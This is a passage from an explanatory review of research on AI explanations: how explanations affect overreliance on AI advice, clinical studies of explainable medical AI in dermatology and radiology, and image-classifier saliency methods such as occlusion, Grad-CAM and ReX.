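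The evidence about wrong advice comes from few cases, because the AI was wrong about only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 logic questions. The overall result is firmer and sets a useful standard, which is that an explanation should improve decisions more than a simple confidence figure does, since the figure is much easier to provide.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that adapted to the AI's confidence. It gave reasons for the AI's answer and, only when confidence was low, for the next most likely answer too. People became less inclined to agree with the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but their decisions did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI's answer doesn't help people much if they can't work out a better one. Users liked the version with reasons written by a person, though they were not significantly more accurate with it. On the beer reviews,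 70% of them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Recent work shows the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, at the edge of statistical significance (95% interval 0% to 33%). But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

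Correct advice can also come with a bad explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which most people who saw a flawed explanation of a correct decision tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. Misleading pictures often persuaded people more than errors in text did, but people were more likely to question the AI when the picture and the text disagreed.

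Counting how often users accept or reject advice can't reveal this problem, because accepting correct advice counts as a success whatever the reason. Suppose the filter rightly labels an insulting comment as toxic but highlights the name of a city. A moderator who rationalizes the highlight makes the right decision but learns something false about the filter, which may mislead her on the next comment that mentions the city. Researchers could detect such false beliefs by following the decisions with a simulation test.

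### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance.

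To illustrate the choice, suppose a worker values her time at 12 cents a minute and the AI is wrong in one case out of five. Solving a case herself takes 60 seconds, and checking the AI's answer using its explanation takes 20. Assume either method catches every mistake.

| What she does | Average cost if a mistake costs 10 cents | Average cost if a mistake costs 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice unchecked | 2 cents | 10 cents |
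| Solves the case herself | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| Checks the advice using the explanation | 4 cents | 4 cents |

When mistakes are cheap, the user accepts all the advice and ignores the explanation. When each mistake costs 50 cents, she still accepts all the advice if it comes without an explanation, because solving a case herself costs more than mistakes cost her per case on average. With the explanation, checking becomes the cheapest option and she stops overrelying on the advice. If the explanation took 55 seconds to follow, checking would cost 11 cents and she would go back to accepting the advice.

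This account suggests that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task and people have a reason to care about mistakes. A route drawn through a large maze meets the first condition, since following the line is quicker than finding a way out and anyone can see where it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in beer reviews saved people in Bansal and colleagues' study little work, because they needed only about 17 seconds for a review and had to read it anyway to find out whether the highlights had missed something. The study did meet the second condition, since bonuses gave people a reason to be careful.

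The explanation must also contain something people can check. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model without showing whether the diagnosis is right. Sources may be more useful for this than reasons. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources could help them reject wrong ones. Explanations and sources could both make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a drawback for systems that depend on users asking for what they need.

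Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions and found that they reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it.

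The measures helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. Reserving the measures for these people would leave everyone else with more overreliance. Their smaller benefit is a reason to look for something that works better for them.

### Testing a tailored explanation

To justify tailoring, an organisation has to show that its tailored explanations work better than the best single explanation it could give everyone. Comparing them with no explanation, or with a poor one, would prove little. It should also compare them with mismatched explanations, by giving some people an explanation made by the same method but from another person's profile. The invented scores below, out of 10 on a test of understanding, show why both comparisons matter.

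| Tailored to the reader | Best single explanation | Tailored to somebody else | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 5 | Matching the explanation to the reader helps |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | A bad match does harm, but one version would serve everyone |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | The new explanations are better, and the matching adds nothing |

Without the third column, the first and last rows would look the same. The organisation in the last row might collect personal data for years when it only needed to give everyone the new explanations. The researchers should choose the best single explanation in a separate, earlier trial, because picking it from the same results would favour a version that scored well by chance.

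Few studies compare tailored explanations with both a single version for everyone and explanations tailored to somebody else. Munduku included orders tailored to somebody else but no carefully chosen single order, while Silva and colleagues included a single format for everyone but no explanations tailored to somebody else.

Studies of when to give explanations need the same controls. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which a system explains its advice only when a user's trust is low. The researchers predicted that this would reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance, and that it would work better than explaining every time. That comparison is the right one for a designer, because a system that always explains doesn't need to track trust. Another group could receive explanations just as often, but at the moments when a different participant's trust was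 low. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from giving fewer explanations, and the system could show them less often without tracking trust.

Such experiments should measure what people can do. The clinic's patients could answer a few questions about which changes would lift their flags. Moderators should review a set of comments that includes some wrong labels, with separate results for right and wrong labels. Many studies also neglect differences between kinds of people. Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 25 included people with different levels of experience, but only five analysed whether experience changed the results.

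The studies in that review averaged 34.5 participants, which would leave 11 or 12 for each column of the last table. If 70% of people pass a test of understanding with the best single explanation and 80% would pass with a tailored one, researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need fewer if each person reads explanations of every kind, as Munduku's participants did, as long as the order varies and each explanation concerns a new case.

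## Explaining medical AI to clinicians and patients

Clinical studies rarely have 290 people in each group, but they do test explanations on people with clearly different jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, lists what three kinds of user may need. An endoscopist, who examines the gut with a camera, may want to see where a suspicious growth is and which features support competing diagnoses. A pathologist may want evidence she can trace to the tissue. A patient needs a plain-language explanation of what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes her options.

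Developers don't always explain their systems to clinicians or patients. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reviews studies of programs that analyse patients' voices, and in every study the explanations suited AI researchers and developers.

### A classifier trained on dermatologists' reasons

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a classifier that gives its reasons in terms dermatologists already use. It looks at magnified photographs of skin and distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from nevi, which are ordinary moles. They built it as follows:

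1. They compiled a list of visual features from the dermatological literature. Grey patterns, white lines and black dots near the edge suggest melanoma, for example, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a nevus.
2. Fourteen dermatologists went through 3,611 images with known biopsy results. They picked the features that explained each diagnosis and outlined them on the image.
3. A neural network learned to predict the features. The training also rewarded it for relying on the regions that the dermatologists had outlined.
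4. The program diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. The user sees the diagnosis, the names of the features, their outlines on the image and the program's confidence.

The third step uses a measure of how well two regions match:

match = 2 × shared area ÷ (outlined area + area the network relied on).

If a dermatologist outlined 100 pixels and the network relied on 60, of which 40 were inside the outline, the match is (2 × 40)/(100 + 60), or 0.5. The mismatch is 1 minus the match, and training minimises the error in predicting the features plus ten times the average mismatch.

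Naming the feature avoids a problem with plain heat maps. If a heat map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a sign of melanoma there will assume the program used that sign, even though the program may have relied on a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. If the explanation names the feature, she can check whether it is there.

The extra information did not reduce accuracy. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. The classifier also relied much more on the mole and less on the surrounding skin than the ordinary network did.

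Clinicians in the same profession don't all share the same reasons. Chanda and colleagues measured how much the features two clinicians chose for the same image overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was only 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the program. The program's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. One annotator, a dermatologist, had chosen this label for most of the nevi, and the program had partly learned that habit. Many of the clinicians who later used the program disagreed with the label.

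### Confidence, trust and accuracy

For the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the program | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the program was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

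The diagnosis alone accounted for nearly all the improvement. The further gain of 0.9 percentage points with explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), and so could the increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses.

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the program by 18%. The average ratings out of 10 rose much less, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The reported percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. Such averages exaggerate the overall increase, because a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100% and a fall from 2 to 1 as only 50%.

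A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the program's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013), a difference of less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

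Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a gain when the earlier one did not. They showed only the feature with the classifier's highest confidence, where the earlier version had listed all of them. The classifier was also more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each image. Practice may also have helped, because everyone saw the same images twice and the explanations always came second. They cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images, but a group that saw the diagnosis without explanations both times would have been a better check on this effect.

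The 2024 classifier used a rule to derive the diagnosis from the features. The 2025 version predicts the diagnosis and the features separately with the same network, so a displayed feature may not be the reason for the diagnosis.

With explanations, 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This split could be due to chance rather than to explanations suiting some dermatologists and harming others, since a single image was enough to move someone from "unchanged" to "worse". If all 76 had benefited equally and their answers had varied independently, about a third would still have scored lower the second time, and only 26% did. To identify people whom explanations really harm, researchers would have to test each of them on many more images.

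The eye tracking showed how much dermatologists looked around the screen. When they saw only the program's diagnosis, their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When they also saw explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Some of this increase must come from there being more on the screen, but nothing in these figures suggests that explanations made the task easier.

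### The wider record

Other clinical experiments have had similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Still, the results rule out any general assumption that explaining a diagnosis makes doctors more accurate.

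An experiment with brain scans resembles the first melanoma study. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies, about one in six, that the review classed as having a low risk of bias.

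The effect on trust varies too. Of ten studies of clinicians' attitudes in Jackson and colleagues' review, four found that explanations increased trust, three that they reduced it and three that they made no difference. Lower trust can be a good result. In two of the three studies that found a reduction, trust fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice. But in three other comparisons, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, an effect sometimes called the "white box paradox", as *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* notes.

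Interviews suggest why explanations often fail to expose mistakes. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews by Naiseh and others with doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they were long, repetitive or slowed down the decision. Others misread them, or looked in them only for support for what they already thought. In a later study by Naiseh's team, 41 practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easiest to understand. They accepted more recommendations when given explanations, but were no better at spotting the wrong ones.

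Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, where doctors also know the patient's history and have other patients waiting.

### When the model is wrong

The most direct test of explanations as a safeguard used AI models that researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants why patients had respiratory failure. Participants saw X-rays and other clinical information, along with a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced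 the model.

Without AI, the participants were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help participants recover the lost accuracy. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, even though pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

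Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what heat maps are meant to convey and what the one in front of them shows. A yellow patch over the collarbones doesn't make it clear that the model has guessed the patient's age. Clinicians could much more easily question a written explanation such as "The main reason for this rating is that the patient is over 80", though the experiment didn't test one.

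Clearer explanations can make doctors accept advice faster without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. In another chest X-ray experiment, 220 American physicians each read eight cases with simulated AI advice, which was wrong in two of them. One group saw boxes around the regions that supported the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. The researchers called these local and global explanations, although the second might be better described as an explanation by example.

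| | Boxes on the patient's X-ray | Comparison with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians made better decisions with the boxes when the advice was right. The difference in the second row could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right in only about a quarter of cases with either explanation. They also accepted advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not it was correct. Yet they didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful or feel significantly more confident, so a questionnaire would have missed the effect. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

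### Specialists and general doctors

The same X-ray experiment included 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. When the AI's advice was right, the general doctors did better with boxes than with a typical X-ray only if the AI reported high confidence, and the radiologists only if it reported low confidence. A radiologist may not need help with a case that is obvious to the AI, while a general doctor may be unable to judge a vague box around a doubtful area. The result supports the idea that doctors with different training use the same explanation differently, but it comes from a three-way comparison and needs to be replicated.

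In a similar experiment by Gaube and others, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, 117 general doctors diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice came with marks on the image (p = 0.042), while 106 radiologists did not improve significantly (p = 0.12). The two results fall just either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, which is weak evidence that the groups differ, so researchers have to test the difference between them directly.

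The melanoma studies disagree about whether expertise affects how much clinicians benefit from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, benefited slightly more. Those who rarely used it had done best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, since the best group in one round tends to do less well in the next. In the 2025 study, years of experience had no relation to the benefit. Chanda and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different kinds of experience. The earlier measure is closer to what an explanation requires, since a senior dermatologist who seldom uses a dermatoscope may not know what "pseudopods at the lesion margin" look like.

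### Explanations that follow clinical reasoning

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten British radiologists to compare three kinds of explanation for an AI's staging of lung cancer. Radiologists stage a cancer, or determine how far it has spread, by assessing the tumour, the nearby lymph nodes and any distant growths on a PET-CT scan, which combines an anatomical image with a map of how actively tissue takes up sugar. Each radiologist staged a case alone, then saw the AI's recommendation, followed by an explanation. The recommendations and explanations were mock-ups based on a consultant's reports.

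| Explanation | What radiologists thought of it |
|---|---|
| Heat map | Easy to use and useful for checking growths, but gave little insight into the stage |
| Plot of the features behind the AI's groupings | Abstract and hard to interpret |
| Decision tree that set out the steps of staging | Won the most trust because it followed clinical reasoning, but took more effort |

Six radiologists ranked the heat map first, and two ranked the decision tree first. Many felt that the deeper explanations were not worth the effort of reading, at least in a simple case. They suggested letting users adjust the depth of an explanation, with more detail for cases on which doctors might reasonably disagree.

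The radiologists disliked the feature plots partly because one showed that the AI classified growths by their distance from the main tumour, which is too crude a rule. Participants tended to blame the explanation for this flaw in the AI's logic. A developer who kept only the explanations that doctors liked might therefore remove the one that exposed the flaw.

The study offers better evidence about preferences than about usefulness. Baskerville and colleagues report that radiologists found all three kinds of explanation significantly useful, but this meant only that the ratings were significantly above 1, the lowest possible mark, and almost any explanation would have met that standard. Only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. Each radiologist also saw just one case per kind of explanation, so a low rating for a decision tree, for example, may reflect a difficult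 case.

Explaining an AI's decision in a doctor's own terms can lower trust when the reasons don't match the conclusion. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 Dutch radiologists looked for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on seven CT scans. An AI model marked nodules and classed them as benign or malignant. Half the radiologists also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location, the features they would use themselves. Trust in the system fell in this group after they used it.

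Two expert radiologists, not the model, had supplied these features, and the participants didn't know this. Ewals and colleagues conclude that trust can suffer when explanations don't consistently support the estimated risk of cancer. The participants may have been right to become suspicious, since the model could have reached its answers in some other way. An unfaithful explanation is easier to doubt when it uses familiar terms, if the reader has the training to notice the mismatch.

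### What patients want and understand

Patients usually lack that training and face different decisions. The invented example below shows three explanations of the same result: the melanoma program has detected grey patterns and white lines.

| Recipient | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | Whether to remove the mole | The two features, outlined on the image, and the program's confidence |
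| General doctor | Whether to refer the patient urgently | The two outlined features, a reference picture of each, and how often the program misses a melanoma |
| Patient | Whether to agree to the removal | "A computer program found two signs that are common in melanoma. It can be wrong. Your dermatologist has also examined the mole and advises removing it so that a laboratory can check it." |

The patient's version separates the program's estimate from the doctor's recommendation, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises. It leaves out the names of the features, which she can't check, but the clinic could show her the image if she asked.

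Patients in the speech-impairment study by M. Kim and others preferred less detail than clinicians did. This is a reason to give patients a short explanation first, but not to withhold further detail.

Doctors are unsure whether patients want explanations of AI. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about programs that read heart tracings, most clinicians said that patients generally don't see the tracing or help to interpret it. One said that "nine times out of ten" explaining things only made patients more anxious. Others felt responsible for telling patients that an algorithm had contributed to a decision. These are doctors' impressions of their patients, and poor explanations might have caused some of the anxiety.

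A patient who wants to contest a decision needs information that a heat map doesn't provide. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* cites four kinds proposed by the philosophers Ploug and Holm: how the system used the patient's data, whether it may be biased, how well it performs and how much it contributed to the decision. The patient with the mole might ask whether the program works as well on her skin colour as on others, and whether the dermatologist would have removed the mole without the program.

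Researchers have also tested when patients need explanations. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI*, had 80 students play patients with stomach trouble. Over six simulated weeks, a pretend AI system called MediBot diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition, then later changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten. One group received a general introduction explaining that MediBot starts with the most likely disease and can be wrong. Another saw a weekly chart with the probability of each disease and the reasons for the current diagnosis. A third group received no explanation.

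The weekly explanations made participants more satisfied around the time the diagnosis changed, but had little effect before or after. The general introduction did not improve satisfaction during those weeks. At the end, both groups with explanations agreed more strongly than the group without them that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. In a second experiment, reasons combined with pictures and examples worked better than reasons in text alone, again mainly during the change. A clinic with little time might therefore save its fullest explanation for the day a diagnosis changes.

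Alam and Mueller relied on self-ratings from healthy students, who had nothing to lose if they misunderstood. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (2026) includes a comprehension test, though the explanations concerned doctors' notes rather than AI decisions. The app rewrote notes for audiences such as children, teenagers or adults. The study's 54 participants answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly (583 of 594) and preferred the rewritten note in 70% of their ratings.

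The high score suggests that the notes were clear, but it can't show that the personalisation helped. When almost everyone answers almost every question correctly, a test can show little difference between a personalised note and a good plain-language note for everybody. The preference for the rewritten versions was also weakest for two notes aimed at younger readers, a migraine note for a teenager and a mental health note for a child.

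### Whether validation matters more

In 2021 Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer false hope in medicine. According to a 2024 paper by Chanda and colleagues, Ghassemi's group held that thorough validation can address doubts about a model's reliability without the problems that explanations bring. Validation means measuring how often the model is right, both on new cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on cases from elsewhere.

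The experiment with biased models supports them. Heat maps failed to alert clinicians to a model that diagnosed pneumonia from age, but anyone who had tested the model separately on patients over 80 would have found the problem. Similarly, the 2025 version of the melanoma classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on images from its usual sources but 76.9% on images from a clinic left out of its training. A dermatologist at a new clinic needs to know about that drop, but she can't learn about it from the features outlined on her screen.

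Chanda and colleagues reply that validation is important but not enough, because doctors also need grounds for trusting a particular diagnosis. A model that is right about 90% of patients may be wrong about this one. Explanations should provide those grounds, but on the evidence so far, doctors often follow wrong advice as readily with an explanation as without one.

Philosophers have debated whether doctors need explanations. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) describes Alex London's argument that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. Citrus fruit, for example, protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew why. Véliz and others object that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Their validation results can therefore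 go out of date, and the tests have to be repeated.

As a compromise, Pierce and colleagues propose that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, but that researchers should keep looking for causal explanations because these will improve care for future patients. Their one immediate demand is that doctors know exactly what a prediction means. A review of programs that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the programs claimed to follow a standard definition, but most of their versions of it left out urine output, the standard's best predictor of the outcome. A doctor who receives a warning from such a program can't know what to do about it, however accurate the program is by its own definition.

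The two sides partly have different recipients in mind. Developers can use explanations to find faults before a model reaches a hospital, as Chanda and colleagues did when they checked that their network focused on the mole. A hospital choosing a model mainly needs validation results, including results for the kinds of patients it treats. The doctor at the bedside needs to know exactly what the model predicts and how often it is wrong before she needs a heat map. If a hospital must choose between explanations and validation, the evidence favours validation.

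### Fitting a profession and fitting a person

Reasonable evidence supports tailoring explanations to a clinician's profession. Dermatologists can check features they already know, and radiologists trusted a tree that followed the steps of staging. General doctors and radiologists also seem to benefit from different explanations in different cases. But none of these studies compared explanations tailored to each profession with mismatched ones and with the best single explanation for all of them.

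The case for tailoring an explanation to an individual clinician is much weaker. In the melanoma and lung nodule studies, everyone in the same condition received the same kind of explanation. Ewals and colleagues gave two tutorials before the lung nodule task, both of which introduced the AI's strengths and weaknesses with three example scans. One tutorial also asked radiologists four questions and gave them feedback on their answers, which was the closest either study came to individual treatment. Understanding of the system improved with both tutorials, and the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how often they changed their assessments. With ten people per tutorial, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the questions and feedback.

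Baskerville and colleagues found no link between the explanations radiologists preferred and their experience of radiology or AI, so a hospital couldn't have used either kind of experience to choose an explanation for them. If radiologists can adjust the depth of an explanation themselves, the hospital doesn't need to choose. A radiologist could look at the heat map in a simple case and open the decision tree in a difficult one.

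Chanda and colleagues suggest a more automatic version, in which a program offers extra detail when it detects that a dermatologist is hesitating or staring at one part of a lesion. They haven't tested it, and it would need a camera tracking the dermatologist's eyes all day. Since their dermatologists looked around most when they disagreed with the program, a simpler design might work as well, in which the dermatologist could enter her own diagnosis first and the program could offer the longer explanation whenever their diagnoses differed.

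## Explaining image classification

Dermatologists can check an explanation such as "white lines" because it names something they can look for. Most explanations of image classifiers only highlight a region. These highlights, called saliency maps, show where in the picture the evidence was but not what it was, so they are harder to understand than they seem. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that relies on an animal's ears. A highlight over the ears doesn't show whether the classifier relied on their pointed tips or their narrow base.

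### Masking one patch at a time

A simple way to find which parts of a picture matter to a classifier is to cover one part at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the most likely label became "tennis ball".

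*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each mask,

importance = 1 − (score with the mask ÷ original score),

and dividing each result by their total gives shares. In the invented example below, a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.80 for "marsh wren", a small brown bird with a white stripe above the eye (birders call it an eyebrow). The bird is sitting among reeds.

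| Masked patch | Score for "marsh wren" | Importance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.32 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Back and wings | 0.64 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Tail | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Reeds | 0.48 | 0.40 | 33% |

The reeds matter twice as much as the bird's back and wings, so the classifier might do badly with a marsh wren photographed away from reeds. The head matters most, but the table doesn't show whether the eyebrow or the shape of the bill was responsible.

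Masking has two other weaknesses. If the head and the back each provide enough evidence alone, covering only one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. A grey square makes the picture unlike any in the classifier's training data, so the square itself may cause part of the drop.

### Grad-CAM

Masking requires a separate run of the model for every patch. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a much quicker method for convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM turns the feature maps into one heat map:

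1. The network processes the photograph and gives each species a score.
2. For one species, here the marsh wren, the program calculates how fast the score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. These rates are the gradients.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives every detector a single weight.
4. At each position in the grid, it multiplies each detector's value by its weight and adds up the results.
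5. It sets negative totals to zero, because they probably belong to other species, and stretches the grid over the photograph.

The heat at a position is therefore

heat = max(0, weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …).

Suppose there are only two detectors, one for streaks with a weight of 0.5 and one for leaves with a weight of −0.2. Where in the image their values are 4 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1, or 1.8. Where they are 1 and 3, the total is −0.1, so the heat is 0. Someone who sees the hot spot can't tell that it came from streaks, because the fourth step adds the detectors' weighted values together. The detectors in a real network also have no labels saying what they detect.

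In Selvaraju and colleagues' example of a photograph with a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted much the same regions as masking did. But unlike masking, which needs only the model's output, Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network, which the owner of a commercial model may refuse. Its maps are also coarse. On two of the networks they used, the map was a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide, and a wren's eyebrow may be narrower than one cell.

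To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heat map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values along the way. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted a tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears. However, they also noticed that guided backpropagation alone produced nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog", which is a reason to doubt that its fine detail explains either answer.

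### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change too. Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed.

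Some other methods multiply the gradients by the picture's own pixel values. People could still make out a bird in the resulting maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, because the bird's outline came from the photograph. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produced very similar pictures. A map that neatly outlines the bird may therefore look convincing for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

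In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training pictures. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Later work made the results harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that they depend on the task. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) pointed out that some of the original comparisons had ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that remove parts of the input reliably pass the test that randomizes the model's weights.

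A failure is therefore a reason to investigate a method further. A pass shows only that the method's maps depend on the model, since a program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, though the 2021 result suggests that even "necessary" is too strong for a test on a single task. Researchers still use them alongside other measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a network as a complementary check. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also shuffles the picture's pixels, which should change the explanation.

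### ReX and sufficient parts of a picture

Saliency maps rank pixels without specifying how many of them matter. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as a sufficient set of pixels that contains no smaller sufficient set. A set is sufficient if the classifier still gives its original answer when a mask covers all the other pixels. Their program for finding such sets is called ReX.

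An image's classification can have several explanations. Suppose the classifier still outputs "marsh wren" when given only the bird's head, or only the back and the reeds, but not when given the back or the reeds alone. The head is then one explanation, and the back with the reeds is another. Masking one patch at a time would not reveal these explanations.

ReX ranks pixels by their responsibility for the answer:

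responsibility = 1 ÷ (number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains this pixel).

A pixel that belongs to no explanation has a responsibility of 0. If we treat each patch of the wren photograph as one large pixel, the head has a responsibility of 1, the back and the reeds have ½ each, and the tail has 0.

Finding exact explanations is impractical. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and each can be visible or masked, so there are 2 to the power of 50,176 combinations. Even checking one proposed explanation is hard, because it means ruling out every smaller set of pixels inside it. Removing pixels one at a time isn't enough, since the classifier's answer might change when one pixel is removed and change back when a second is removed too. Chockler and colleagues prove that this check is co-NP-complete. A method that was always fast would also give a fast way to determine whether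 a given logical formula can never be true, and nobody knows one.

ReX therefore looks for approximate explanations:

1. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on the 14 ways of keeping some but not all of them.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility based on the combinations that preserve the answer.
3. It divides the important rectangles into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one fully visible while dividing the other.
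4. It stops dividing when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts are equally responsible.
5. It repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results.
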